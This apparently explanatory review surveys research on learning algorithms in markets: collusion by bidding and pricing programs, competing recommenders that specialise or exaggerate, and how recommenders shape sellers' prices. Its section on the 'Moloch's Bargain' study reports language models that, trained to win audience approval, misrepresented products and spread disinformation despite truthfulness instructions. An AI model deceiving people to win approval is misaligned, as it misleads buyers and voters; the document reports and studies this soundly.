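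The study has no competitive spread to compare these results with, and different quotes don't rule out collusion. Two copies of B1 had a slightly wider spread than B1 alone, so adding a competitor brought traders no benefit. B2 quoted a much narrower spread against B1 and earned slightly more than either copy, which suggests that the copies could have gained by competing harder. But the copies had never trained together, so they can't have learned to collude with each other. The experiment is better evidence of how programs with different goals perform against each other than of whether market makers will collude.

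### Which rules and feedback matter

Banchio and Skrzypacz tried several other changes to the first-price auction.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| The winner pays a mix of the two bids | More often competitive as the payment gets closer to the second-highest bid |
| A third learning bidder joins | Low bids are harder to sustain, but return if the programs are more patient |
| A random outside bid is added to each auction | Mostly bids of 0.60 and 0.65, when 0.50 would be best for the two programs jointly |
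| The seller refuses bids below 0.20 | Bids are higher but still below the competitive level |
| Programs can effectively sit out an auction | More coordination on the lowest bid, 0.05 |

The last result helps explain why the programs didn't usually reach 0.05 in the main experiment. A bid that low almost never wins while the rival is bidding at random, so the programs soon stop using it. If the rival sometimes doesn't bid, low bids win more often. A minimum price can have a similar side effect, because any bid below it is equivalent to not bidding.

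Telling bidders the winning bid had a much larger effect. The benefit depends on bidders using that information to work out what other bids would have earned. Banchio and Skrzypacz warn that the disclosure could backfire with more sophisticated programs, because a program with a memory could use it to detect when a rival outbids it and learn to punish that rival.

Financial regulators face a similar problem. Preventing programs from using past prices would disrupt price-trigger strategies, but Dou and colleagues warn that limits on memory or complexity could worsen the learning bias. Calculating what larger orders would have earned should reduce that bias, but to do this a program would need a good estimate of how its orders move the price.

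## What do recommenders learn when users choose between them?

Recommenders that compete for users tend to learn to serve the users they already have. Each one gets data only from the people who choose it, so it improves for them and may come to serve everyone else poorly. Users can still be better off, because several specialised services may suit them better than one general service. Competition can also discourage a recommender from exploring, since users may leave while it experiments. The evidence comes from theory and simulations. Some simulations use real data about people, but none track real users moving between platforms.

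### The feedback loop

Suppose platforms A and B each predict how much users will like a new kind of video. Half of the users would rate it 0 and the other half 1. Each platform makes one prediction for everyone, and its error for a user is the squared difference between the prediction and the user's rating.

1. By chance, A's early data contain slightly more users who rate the video 0. A predicts 0.45 and B predicts 0.55.
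2. Users with a rating of 0 get an error of 0.20 from A and 0.30 from B, so they choose A. Users with a rating of 1 choose B for the same reason.
3. A now sees only ratings of 0 and lowers its prediction to 0. B raises its prediction to 1.
4. Both platforms now make perfect predictions for their own users, and nobody has a reason to switch.

Amplification has turned a small accident in the early data into a complete split of the market. Each platform specialised unintentionally, just by reducing the error on the data it had.

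### When exploring drives users away

A and B learned only by recording ratings. Most recommenders also have to explore, and users who get poor items while they do may leave.

*Competing bandits* (Mansour, Slivkins and Wu, 2017) studies two firms that face the same bandit problem. Each arriving user picks a firm, the firm picks one of several options (such as a list of search results), and only that firm learns how satisfied the user was. All users have the same tastes. Each firm commits to a learning algorithm in advance and wants as many users as possible.

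A greedy algorithm always picks the option that looks best so far and never explores on purpose, so it often does badly when it has no competitor. But when two firms compete and every user picks the one with the higher expected quality, a greedy algorithm is the best strategy for both. Users in this model know both algorithms, so when one firm is due to experiment, they expect slightly worse service from it and go to its greedy rival. The first firm then gets no new data and can't improve, while the rival's expected quality never falls, so all later users choose the rival too.

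A firm can benefit from exploring if some users choose between firms at random. It then always gets some data, and if its algorithm is sufficiently better, it eventually attracts everyone who isn't choosing at random. However, a rival can beat any such algorithm by copying it and mixing in some greedy choices. If the probability of choosing a firm instead rises smoothly with its quality, a smaller advantage is enough for exploration to help, but the better firm may end up with only slightly more than half of the users.

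*Competing Bandits* (Aridor, Mansour and colleagues, 2020) simulates a version where users know less about the firms. Users go to the firm with the higher average satisfaction among its last 100 users. Both firms have the same ten options, which satisfy users with fixed but unknown probabilities. Each firm first serves some users without competition, and then 2,000 users choose between the firms. The researchers ran this simulation on 1,000 sets of probabilities for each of three environments.

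One of the algorithms they tested was Thompson sampling, which picks each option with the probability that it is the best one, given the data so far. It therefore explores a lot at first and less as it learns. Without competition, it beat the greedy algorithm in the long run. With competition, the result depended on how much it had learned beforehand:

| Options' chances of satisfying a user | Thompson sampling's share against greedy, 20 early users | 250 early users | 500 early users |
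|---|---|---|---|
| Many very low or very high | 31% | 72% | 75% |
| Spread evenly from 25% to 75% | 44% | 52% | 58% |
| One at 70%, nine at 50% | 68% | 62% | 65% |

With 20 early users, Thompson sampling was still trying out poor options when the competition began. This hurt it less in the third environment, where even the worst options satisfied half of the users.

A firm that lost users early rarely recovered. In the first environment with 20 early users, every user chose the same firm from start to finish in at least half of the simulations. Aridor and colleagues call this a "death spiral", in which a firm that falls behind has fewer users to learn from and so falls further behind. Random choices by users can prevent this, but the effect is slow. When 10% of users chose at random, Thompson sampling's share in this environment was 43% after 2,000 users and 76% after 10,000. Without random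 choices, its share stayed at about 30%.

A head start also made exploration worthwhile. A firm that served 200 users before its rival arrived did best with Thompson sampling, because it could explore during that time without losing users to a competitor. In the first environment, a greedy newcomer then got only 12% of the later users, compared with 69% when both firms started together. The newcomer's share was 15% when the older firm kept only its data from the head start, and 34% when it kept only its reputation. Data can therefore be a considerable barrier to entry, even when the newcomer needs no money or special technology.

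### The inverted-U relation

Economists have long argued that firms innovate most when competition is neither very weak nor very strong, an inverted-U relationship. Mansour and colleagues find the same shape for the quality of learning algorithms. If users choose at random, a firm gets half of them whatever it does, so it has no reason to adopt a better algorithm. If users always pick the firm that looks better, a firm can't explore without losing them. Between these extremes, a better algorithm attracts users, and the firm keeps enough of them to benefit from it. A better algorithm can lose here even if it costs nothing, whereas the usual economic explanation for the inverted U involves the cost of research.

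The low-competition end of the curve depends on firms caring only about how many users they have. Aridor and colleagues note that a monopolist that cared about users' satisfaction would choose the best algorithm available. In their simulations, users did best when one firm had a head start and used Thompson sampling. They did about as well with one greedy firm as with two, and adding more greedy firms didn't help them.

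### Predictors that specialise by accident

Recommenders can specialise only when users want different things. *Competing AI* (Ginart, Zhang and Kwon, 2021) simulates users who differ. Several identical learning programs each start with a few random examples. Each time a user arrives, every program makes a prediction about the user, who then picks one program and gives it their data. The user is e^α times as likely to pick a program that predicted correctly as one that predicted wrongly. At α = 0 users choose at random, and at α = 2 they favour a correct program over a wrong one by about seven to one.

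As α rose, the programs specialised. On a dataset of five hand gestures, three of four neural networks each became good at recognising one gesture and the fourth at two, and each did poorly on the rest. On census data about income, with eight networks competing, one specialised in men and another in women. To measure the effect on accuracy, Ginart and colleagues compared the programs with others that had received the same amount of data from randomly chosen users. The competing programs were less accurate over the whole population, and the gap grew with α.

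The same happened with simulated recommenders whose users came back repeatedly and learned which service suited them. After 200,000 rounds, these recommenders were worse at choosing items for a random member of the population than recommenders whose users did not choose between services.

Users got more accurate predictions as α rose because they were better at finding the right program. Having more programs to choose from helped only up to a point. For one learning method on the gesture data, predictions were most accurate with 16 programs. Adding programs beyond that left each one with too little data to learn much, while having fewer limited users' choice. This peak partly reflects the design, which fixed the total number of users.

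### Why each group ends up with one platform

In *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining*, Dean, Curmei and colleagues (2022) prove that splits like the one between A and B are typical. In their model, groups of users gradually move towards platforms that serve them with less error, and each platform adjusts its model to reduce the average error on its current users. In almost every stable outcome, each group uses only one platform. A group can stay divided if several platforms are ideal for it, but a slight change in its needs would end the division.

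The two-platform example shows why. Suppose a fraction c of each group uses the platform that suits it better and the rest use the other one. A's best prediction is then 1 − c and B's is c. The average error that users experience is

c(1 − c) = 0.25 − (c − 0.5)².

Total error is highest when both groups split evenly between the platforms, and it falls as the groups separate. An even split is an equilibrium, because both platforms predict 0.5 and nobody gains by switching, but it is unstable, because any small imbalance starts the feedback loop. The general proof uses the fact that, once the platforms have adjusted to their users, total error is a concave function of how the groups divide. Its lowest points are therefore at the extremes, where each group is entirely on one platform.

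Dean and colleagues regard this as mostly good for users. Groups reduce the error they experience when they move, and platforms reduce it again when they adjust, so the total error never rises. With only one platform, a badly served minority may leave, and the platform then has even less data to improve its service to them. If there are several platforms, the minority can move to one that learns from them. More platforms can also reduce the total error further. If a platform splits into two identical halves and some group on it isn't ideally served, the even division is unstable, and a small disturbance leads to an outcome with lower total error.

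However, the process can stop at a poor outcome. Suppose 45% of users have a rating of 0, 45% have 1 and 10% have 5. Ideally, one platform would serve the first two groups and predict 0.5, and the other would serve the third and predict 5, for an average squared error of 0.225. But if one platform starts with only the first group and the other with the rest, they will predict 0 and 1.73. The average squared error is then 1.31, but no group would do better by moving. Groups can also be worse off when a new platform arrives, as some were in a simulation with 50 groups.

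### Two measures of the same outcome

Ginart and colleagues emphasise the harm to predictors, while Dean and colleagues emphasise the benefit to users, but they average over different people. In the example, each platform's error over the whole population, including people who don't use it, is 0.25 + (c − 0.5)². Specialisation therefore raises this error by exactly as much as it lowers the error users experience.

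| Share of each group on the platform that suits it | Predictions of A and B | Average error users experience | Each platform's error over everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 75% | 0.25 and 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| 90% | 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.41 |
| 100% | 0 and 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The first row is equivalent to one shared model that predicts 0.5 for everybody. In the last row, each platform has twice the shared model's error over the whole population, but no user experiences any error.

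A platform's error over all users still matters if it wants to grow, and it matters to people who can't easily tell which platform suits them. A newcomer who picked A or B at random would face an expected error of 0.5. Specialisation also leaves each user with only one good option. If B closed, its users would get an error of 1 from A until A had learned from them.

All of this assumes that users know what they like and that their tastes stay the same. But recommenders may change users' preferences or attract users by presenting items misleadingly, which would make the error a poor guide to users' welfare.

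### The overspecialisation trap

People choose platforms for reasons such as habit and loyalty, as well as for accuracy. *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice* (Narang, Dean and colleagues, 2026) models this by giving each user a fixed favourite platform. The user goes to the favourite with probability τ, and otherwise to whichever platform has the lowest error for them. The chosen platform then adjusts its model slightly to fit that user better.

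Narang and colleagues prove that the models converge under this rule for any τ. Competing learners often don't converge, but these do because each adjustment tends to reduce the sum of all the platforms' errors on their own users.

The outcome can still be poor for an individual platform. A learner can overspecialise, fitting its present users so closely that it serves everyone else badly and never gets the data to improve. Narang and colleagues prove that when τ is at least 0.5, this is unavoidable in some markets. For any small error and any large error we choose, there is a market where a single shared model could achieve the small error over the whole population, but some platform ends up with at least the large one.

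For example, suppose 1% of users have a rating of 10 and favour platform A, while the rest have a rating of 0 and favour B. A learns to predict 10, which is exactly right for its own users but gives it an error of 99 over the whole population. A shared model would predict 0.1 and have an error of 0.99. In the construction Narang and colleagues use for the proof, the ratio between these errors is always 1 divided by A's share of users, so it is extreme only when A has very few users.

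When τ is below 0.5, the outcome can depend on where the platforms start. Suppose that, in the example with two equal groups, users with a rating of 0 favour A and those with a rating of 1 favour B. If τ is 0.3, A can end up predicting 0 and B 1, as before, but A can also settle at 0.7 and B at 0.3. Then 70% of each group use the platform they like less because it is more accurate for them, and the other 30% stay with the platform they favour despite its larger error.

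### Learning from rivals' outputs

A platform could escape the trap by finding out what its rivals predict for users it never sees. For example, it could open accounts on a rival service and record the recommendations. Narang and colleagues call this probing. The platform collects rivals' predictions for a sample of user profiles from the whole population, treats them as if they were real ratings, and trains on them alongside its own data. It needs to know which rivals to ask:

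| What the platform knows | Whose predictions it uses | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about its rivals | The median of all platforms | Most have good models for the whole population |
| A promising group of rivals | The median of that group | Most of the group have good models for the whole population |
| Which rival is the market leader | The leader's | The leader has a good model for the whole population |
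| Each user's favourite platform | That favourite's | Each platform has fitted its own users well |

The last method works even if every platform is overspecialised, because it combines what each one knows about its own users.

But probing can make a platform worse for its existing users. In the example with two equal groups, A can make only one prediction for everyone. If it gives the collected predictions a weight of p = 1 in training, twice the total weight of its own users, it will predict 0.33. Its error over the whole population drops from 0.5 to 0.28, but its own users' error rises from 0 to 0.11. Real recommenders have some data about each user and can make different predictions for different people. If A could tell the two groups apart, it could copy B's predictions for B's users and keep its current prediction for its own, which would give everyone two good platforms to choose from.

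Narang and colleagues also prove a limit on a platform's error after probing. With enough collected predictions and a suitable training setup, its error over the whole population is very likely to be at most 6B + (6 + 2/p)ε, where B is the error of the copied predictions and ε is the error of the best shared model. This guarantee is loose, so it is useful only when overspecialisation is severe. In the two-group example, B is 0 and ε is 0.25, so the limit is 2, four times A's error without probing.

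The gains were clearer in simulations. One used film ratings from 69,474 users of the website MovieLens, with five platforms predicting ratings for 200 films. Narang and colleagues grouped similar users together and gave each group a different favourite platform, with τ set to 0.7. One platform probed its rivals by querying each user's favourite platform, which reduced its own mean squared error over the whole population from about 6.2 to 3.5.

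In a similar simulation with census data, the probing platform's accuracy at predicting whether people had a job rose from about 60% to 78%, within about one percentage point of the accuracy of a model trained on everyone's data. Collecting about 50 predictions from a population of 38,221 was enough for most of the gain. Probing still helped when some of the questions went to a random platform instead of the user's favourite.

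The simulated preferences probably make the problem look more regular than it is, because similar people always favour the same platform. Real users may choose a platform because their friends use it or because it came with their phone, which would give each platform a more varied audience. Only one platform probed its rivals, and it did so once, before training. Narang and colleagues warn that if all platforms kept copying each other while they learned, errors could build up as models trained on other models' output. Developers of language models already use one-off copying. For example, researchers trained the model Alpaca on text generated by OpenAI's GPT-3.5.

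## Does competition between recommenders serve users or distort what they see?

Competition serves users well when they can tell which recommender is good for them and can act on it. When they can't, they may be stuck with a mediocre service, or the platform that exaggerates most may win. Both conclusions rest almost entirely on theory and simulations. Only one of the studies below involved human participants, who compared pairs of product descriptions, and none observed rival platforms in operation.

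### When better service wins users

The usual argument for competition is that platforms lose users they serve badly. *Competition, Alignment, and Equilibria in Digital Marketplaces* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Haghtalab, 2022) examines this argument in a model of two platforms that face the same bandit problem. Each platform commits to a learning algorithm, aiming to attract as many users as possible. Users then pick a platform and stay with it.

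When two platforms compete for a single user, the user always gets the best service that any available algorithm can provide, because if one platform chose a worse algorithm, the other could win the user with a better one.

With many users, quality also depends on how much data a platform has. Suppose there are 100 users, and the best algorithm is worth 60 to each user if it learns from one person and 90 if it learns from all of them. A worse algorithm is worth 65 with everyone's data. If everyone is on a platform with the worse algorithm, a user who switches alone to a rival with the best algorithm gets 60 instead of 65, so nobody leaves, even though all of them would get 90 if they moved together.

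When the platforms keep their data separate, any quality from 60 to 90 can be an equilibrium in this example. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove this for a broad class of algorithms that improve with more data. Competition still guarantees a quality of at least 60, because a platform that offered only 55 would lose its users even if they couldn't coordinate. But a platform that enters the market first can attract everyone and then keep quality at 60, so the worst equilibrium is quite plausible.

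The range shrinks if users care less about the future. Users who care only about the next recommendation gain nothing from data that arrives later, so competition gives them exactly what they want. This fits the previous section, where greedy algorithms succeeded among such users.

### Sharing data between rivals

Policy reports have proposed shared access to data as a remedy for the dominance of large platforms. In the model, sharing removes the advantage of size but gives users a reason to avoid exploration. Suppose trying an unproven option leaves the user who receives it worse off by 1 on average, and what the platforms learn is worth 0.05 to each of the 100 users. That learning is worth 5 in total but only 0.05 to the user who tried the option. Each user therefore prefers to rely on other people's trials and use a platform that experiments less, so a platform that explored as much as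 would be best for everyone would lose its users.

Jagadeesan and colleagues prove this for a choice between a safe option of known value and a risky one that may be better or worse. When the platforms share data and both choose the same algorithm, quality is always below the best achievable level. If users also give future rewards full weight, quality is above the worst level possible with separate data. Whether sharing helps therefore depends on which equilibrium the market would have reached without it.

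### Advisers with opposing biases

The platforms in that model aim only to attract users. Real platforms may also want users to take a particular action, such as buying a sponsor's product. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) shows that competition can cancel out such biases if some weighted average of the providers' goals matches the user's goal.

The main example is a doctor who consults AI advisers sponsored by different drug makers. Half of the patients need drug X and half need drug Y. The doctor gets a payoff of 1 for prescribing the right drug and 0 for the wrong one. Each adviser gets the same payoff as the doctor, plus 2 whenever the doctor prescribes its sponsor's drug.

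| | Doctor | Adviser for X | Adviser for Y | Average of advisers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor always prescribes X | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Every patient gets the right drug | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The adviser for X wants the doctor to always prescribe X. But the adviser for Y can raise its payoff from 0.5 to 2 by revealing which drug each patient needs, so the first row can't be an equilibrium. The general proof works the same way. The advisers' average payoff rises and falls with the doctor's, so if honest advice would help the doctor, at least one adviser must gain by giving it. If the average matches the user's goal only to within ε, the user's payoff is within 2ε of what a perfectly aligned adviser would provide.

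This version of the result assumes that the doctor knows each adviser's behavior, responds optimally, and could learn the best treatment from a single honest adviser. Collina and colleagues also prove versions for users who make mistakes and for users who choose one provider after a trial period.

The condition on goals may be harder to meet. If both drug makers profit from unnecessary prescriptions, no weighted average of their goals removes that bias. Rival video platforms may likewise all aim to keep people watching for longer. In one experiment, Collina and colleagues varied a prompt in 100 ways so that a language model judged films slightly differently each time. A weighted average of these judgements came much closer to average human ratings than any single judgement did. Averaging can remove errors that vary from one judgement to the next, but not a commercial interest that all the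 providers share.

### Rivals that shape their users' tastes

The discussion so far has assumed that users have fixed goals. But recommendations can change what people like, and a recommender that learns from the changed tastes may amplify its own influence. *Influencing Bandits* (Nadkarni, Manjunath and Moharir, 2024) models two recommenders that try to shift the same population in opposite directions.

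Suppose recommender A's goal is for more people to prefer thrillers, and B's is for more to prefer comedies. Whenever a user likes a recommendation, the population's tastes shift slightly towards that genre, for example because the user writes a good review. If the user dislikes it, they shift towards the other genre. Users also become more likely to return to a recommender when people who share their tastes have liked its suggestions.

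A recommender can sometimes promote thrillers best by recommending comedies. If comedy fans like 60% of comedies and 20% of thrillers, showing them a comedy shifts the population towards thrillers the 40% of the time they dislike it, while showing them a thriller does so only the 20% of the time they like it. In general, a recommender promoting thrillers should show them to a group only if the group's probabilities of liking the two genres add up to more than 1.

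Nadkarni and colleagues simulated several markets for 1,000 periods. In some markets, one recommender became more popular with both groups, while in others each recommender became more popular with a different group. The table shows an example of each outcome, with long-run averages calculated from the model's rules.

| | One recommender leads | The population splits |
|---|---|---|
| Thriller fans like thrillers / comedies | 90% / 40% | 70% / 50% |
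| Comedy fans like thrillers / comedies | 20% / 60% | 60% / 80% |
| What A recommends | Each group's favourite genre | Thrillers to everyone |
| What B recommends | Each group's less favoured genre | Comedies to everyone |
| A's share of thriller fans | 86% | 63% |
| A's share of comedy fans | 67% | 33% |
| Population preferring thrillers, A alone | 80% | 67% |
| Population preferring thrillers, B alone | 33% | 29% |
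| Population preferring thrillers, both present | 70% | 47% |

Competition moderates each recommender's influence, but it doesn't restore people's original tastes. In this model, the long-run shares don't depend on what the population preferred at the start. The split in the second market resembles the specialisation through user choice in the previous section, except that the recommenders here also change how many people belong to each group.

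Nadkarni and colleagues call these results preliminary. Both recommenders start with the probability that each group will enjoy each genre, and neither takes its own popularity into account. A recommender designed to keep its users would be less likely to show them things they dislike, so B might do better in the first market by changing its strategy.

### Competing friend recommenders

*Modelling the Recommender Alignment Problem* (Carvalho, 2022) simulates competition between recommenders that suggest new contacts on a social network. The 1,000 users either cooperate with their neighbours or exploit them, and they tend to copy neighbours who are doing better. A user connected to an exploiter may drop the link and ask a recommender for a new contact. The goal of an engagement-maximising recommender is to receive many of these requests, so it benefits when users keep meeting exploiters. The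 goal of an aligned recommender is for as many users as possible to end up cooperating.

Users can also switch to the recommender used by a neighbour who is doing better. Each recommender suggests only its own users as contacts, so the aligned recommender's users tend to meet cooperators, earn more and attract imitators.

| Recommenders in the market | Final share of cooperators |
|---|---|
| Engagement maximiser only | 0.06 |
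| Aligned recommender only | 0.52 |
| 90% start with the engagement maximiser, 10% with the aligned one | 0.47 |
| Simple local rule only | 0.00 |
| 90% start with the local rule, 10% with the engagement maximiser | 0.00 |
| 90% start with the local rule, 10% with the aligned recommender | 0.36 |

The local rule picks the new contact from among the old contact's neighbours. When the aligned recommender entered the engagement maximiser's market, its share of users grew from 10% to about 56% on average over 30 runs. The engagement maximiser did not spread among users of the local rule.

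Of the simulations, this one gives the most favourable result for competition, but it depends on two strong assumptions. Users can see how well their neighbours are doing, which is a fairly good guide to which recommender is better for them. The recommenders also can't change their behaviour in response to competition. Carvalho trained recommenders in smaller networks but used fixed rules in the competition, where the aligned recommender suggests random cooperators and the engagement maximiser suggests random users. Carvalho warns that a recommender that learned under competition might serve users well until it dominated the market and then start to exploit them.

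### When platforms exaggerate

Users often see only a description before they choose. Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation*, model a personal software agent that collects one recommendation from each of several platforms and picks one for its user. Each item has a true value r between 0 and 1, and the platform reports

r + λ(1 − r),

where λ is the amount of exaggeration, also between 0 and 1. An item worth 0.6 gets a report of 0.8 when λ is 0.5, and a report of 1 when λ is 1. Exaggerating costs nothing, and the agent learns the true value only of the item its user chooses.

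If the agent takes reports at face value, there is an equilibrium in which every platform exaggerates as much as possible by reporting 1, because a lower report would only lose it users. Every item then looks perfect, so the agent effectively chooses at random, and adding more platforms doesn't help the user find the best one. The proof doesn't show that platforms that learn would reach this equilibrium.

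The agent can record how much each platform has exaggerated to this user and subtract that amount from the platform's future reports. This credibility check can help even if the platforms keep exaggerating. If two platforms both report 1, but one has usually delivered 0.9 and the other 0.3, the agent can still tell them apart. Collina and colleagues assume in their main result that users already know how their advisers behave, whereas here the agent has to find out by trying each platform.

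Users can lose a lot at first while finding out which platforms deliver what they report. Suppose there are 20 platforms. The user's home platform always delivers 0.5, one rival delivers 1, and the other 18 deliver nothing. All of them report 1, and one visit is enough to correct a platform's record.

1. In the first round, every platform looks the same, so the user gets (1 + 0.5)/20 = 0.075 on average.
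2. Each visit exposes at most one worthless platform. By round 10, at least nine of them are still unvisited and look just as good as the best one.
3. In round t, the user therefore gets at most 1.5/(20 − t) on average, which is 0.15 in round 10.

Over the first 10 rounds, average utility is at most 0.15, compared with 0.5 for a user who stayed at home. Averaging the limits for the individual rounds gives a tighter bound of 0.11. The problem persists even if the user finds the best platform early, because the agent keeps trying others that look equally good.

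Zheng and colleagues prove that, when each platform exaggerates by a steady amount, the average loss shrinks in proportion to the number of platforms divided by the number of rounds. In this example, if the agent rarely chooses a lower-scoring platform by chance, the user is ahead on average after about 40 rounds. The guarantee weakens if platforms keep changing how much they exaggerate, because past records then predict current reports less well. A smarter agent might also keep returning to a platform that has already delivered 1.

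Zheng and colleagues also simulated 16 platforms that used Exp3, the randomised bandit algorithm from the pricing studies, to learn how much to exaggerate. Each simulation had 128 users and 4,096 rounds. The table shows how much better or worse off users were on average than if they had stayed with their original platform.

| Market | Without checks | With checks | 95% interval with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
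| Synthetic | −0.039 | +0.048 | 0.039 to 0.058 |
| Amazon-based, value measured by similarity to the user's tastes | −0.014 | −0.008 | −0.016 to 0.0004 |
| Amazon-based, value measured by predicted ratings | +0.006 | +0.009 | 0.002 to 0.015 |

Credibility checks helped in all three cases, but whether competition itself helped depended on the market. In the synthetic market, the best available item was worth 0.178 more on average than the original platform's item. In the similarity-based Amazon market, the advantage was only 0.039, and the agent lost 0.046 by sometimes choosing worse items at random, so users would have been slightly worse off even with perfectly honest descriptions. Results also varied widely between users, and about a third of those in the synthetic market still lost out despite the average gain.

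The "platforms" in the Amazon-based simulations are groups of similar musical products, not actual sellers. It is also unclear which measure of value is better. Similarity to a user's tastes had a weak or negative correlation with the few real ratings available, and the model that predicted ratings was no more accurate than a much simpler one.

### Language models trained to win audiences

Zheng and colleagues represent exaggeration as a single number, while El and Zou (2025) studied actual text in *Moloch's Bargain*. They trained two small open language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write messages that audiences prefer. The models wrote sales pitches for Amazon products, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news articles.

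For each product, candidate or article, a model wrote two messages. GPT-4o-mini simulated twenty people with different personal profiles, who each commented on both messages and picked a favourite. The simpler training method taught the model to imitate the message most of them preferred, and the other, called text feedback, also taught it to predict their comments. The researchers then compared the trained models with the originals on new material, and used GPT-4o to flag harmful messages.

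The table shows the results for text feedback. In an even contest, each model would win 50% of the choices, so a gain of 5 points means the trained model won 55%.

| Task and model | Gain over the original model | Type of harm | Harmful messages before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 points | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 points | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
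| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 points | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 points | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 points | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 points | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception increased in five of these six cases, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. In one example, a trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. In another, it raised the death toll in a news story from 78 to 80. Populist language also became more common in campaign statements, as did encouragement of unsafe behaviour in social media posts.

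The study's best-known figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation, is the increase from 1.7% to 4.8% in the fifth row. The abstract also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods.

Most messages remained free of flagged harm, apart from populist language, which already appeared in about a quarter of campaign statements before training. Llama's social media posts became more popular while containing less disinformation, so deception isn't always necessary to win an audience. Qwen's sales pitches contained more misrepresentation, even though the model gained almost no popularity.

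The human test covered only one of these cases, Llama's sales pitches. People preferred the trained model's text in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%), close to the result with simulated customers. They judged which text made them more likely to buy, but didn't receive the product or find out whether the description was accurate. Like the agent without credibility checks, they therefore had no way to penalise exaggeration.

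It is also unclear how much of the deception comes from competition. During training, each model's messages competed only with other messages by the same model, and no rival was learning at the same time. A monopolist that trained a model to be persuasive might get the same result. Competition would matter if it gave firms a stronger reason to train models this way. El and Zou argue that it does, but they did not test this.

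### Creators competing for a place in the ranking

Recommenders also create competition among content creators. Suppose 70 users want football videos and 30 want chess videos. Two creators each choose one topic, and the platform shows every user a matching video if there is one. If both creators choose the same topic, they split its viewers equally.

Suppose two creators can each make football or chess videos for an audience of 70 football fans and 30 chess fans. If both make football videos, each gets 35 viewers. A creator who switched to chess would get only 30, so both stay with football and the chess fans get nothing. The ranking algorithm shows people what they want from the videos available, but it gives the creators no reason to make the missing ones. With 60 football fans and 40 chess fans, one creator would gain by switching, from 30 viewers to 40, and everyone would have something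 to watch.

*How Bad Is Top-K Recommendation under Competing Content Creators?* (Yao et al., 2023) proves an upper limit on the share of user welfare lost to competition among creators. In its model, the platform shows each user the K most relevant items, users choose among them partly at random, and creators learn what to make with no-regret algorithms. The limit depends on K and on how random users' choices are. It is low when the platform shows many items and users don't always pick the top one, because a creator can then attract some viewers without being ranked first.

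## How do recommender systems change what pricing and bidding algorithms learn?

A marketplace's recommender determines which products each customer sees, which affects how much a seller's pricing program earns from any given price. In simulations, pricing programs learn to charge more when the recommender maximises revenue, and less when it favours what is best for customers. A platform could use its recommender to break up collusion among its sellers, but a platform that earns its money from commission may prefer high prices. Programs that learn to bid less for advertising may also charge customers less.

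### How display changes the reward

Suppose the two sellers from the pricing example trade on a platform that shows customers only the cheaper product, or shows each product to half of them when prices are equal. Under that example's demand equations, a seller whose product is shown to all the customers sells 15 − 1.5p units at price p.

When customers could see both products, a seller that cut its price from 5 to 3.75 raised its profit from 25 to 28.1. Under the new rule, it earns 18.75 if both sellers charge 5, and 37.5 if it alone cuts its price to 4.90. This tiny cut doubles its profit, so a program that experiments with prices gets a much stronger signal to undercut.

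The table shows what this does to consumer surplus, the value customers get from their purchases beyond what they pay.

| What customers see | Sellers' behaviour | Price | Consumer surplus | Sellers' combined revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both products | Compete | 3.33 | 44.4 | 44.4 |
| Both products | Collude | 5 | 25 | 50 |
| Only the cheaper one | Compete | 0 | 75 | 0 |
| Only the cheaper one | Collude | 5 | 18.8 | 37.5 |

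If the sellers compete, they undercut each other down to cost, and customers gain far more from the low price than they lose from having less choice. If the sellers manage to collude, customers pay the same as before and have one fewer product to choose from. The price would have to fall from 5 to 4.23 to make up for the missing product.

### What the recommender maximises

Xu, Lee and Tan (2023), in *Algorithmic Collusion or Competition*, simulate this with a more realistic model of customers, which they estimated from hotel searches on the travel site Expedia. Expedia had shown some travellers hotels in random order, so a hotel's position was unrelated to its quality. In the model, a customer sees a ranked list with prices and can click on a product to learn more about it. Each click takes effort, slightly more for products further down, and the customer stops when another click no longer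 seems worth the effort.

Xu and colleagues simulated a market in which three sellers use Q-learning to choose among ten prices between 0.50 and 2.59, and a recommender shows each customer two of the three products. They ran 50 simulations for each type of recommender, each lasting three million periods.

| Recommender | Average price | Sellers' revenue | Consumer utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises revenue | 2.38 | 0.258 | 0.375 |
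| Random display | 1.66 | 0.216 | 0.477 |
| Maximises consumer utility | 0.91 | 0.117 | 0.651 |

The revenue-maximising recommender pushed prices close to the top of the price list. When all three sellers charge a high price and one cuts, the recommender earns less by showing that seller, so it shows the other two. The seller that cut loses customers, and its pricing program learns not to cut again.

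Xu and colleagues call this a collusive equilibrium, but the punishment comes from the recommender maximising revenue, and rival programs don't have to do anything. The results were much the same when the researchers replaced Q-learning with simple bandit algorithms that don't look ahead. High prices can therefore arise this way even if sellers' programs haven't learned to retaliate, and a regulator that examined only those programs could miss the cause.

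Under the utility-maximising recommender, prices were lower but less steady. One seller usually charged less than the other two and sold more, but the others made more on each sale, so all three earned about the same.

### Why showing more products can hurt customers

Prices respond to what the recommender shows. If prices were fixed, customers couldn't lose from seeing more products, as long as looking at them took little effort. Xu and colleagues varied the number of products that the utility-maximising recommender displayed and how much customers' tastes differed between products.

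| Difference between products | Products shown | Average price | Consumer utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.64 | 0.536 |
| None | 2 | 0.88 | 0.618 |
| None | 3 | 0.94 | 0.636 |
| Medium | 1 | 0.69 | 0.552 |
| Medium | 2 | 0.91 | 0.651 |
| Medium | 3 | 1.31 | 0.613 |
| High | 1 | 0.69 | 0.610 |
| High | 2 | 0.88 | 0.747 |
| High | 3 | 1.76 | 0.657 |

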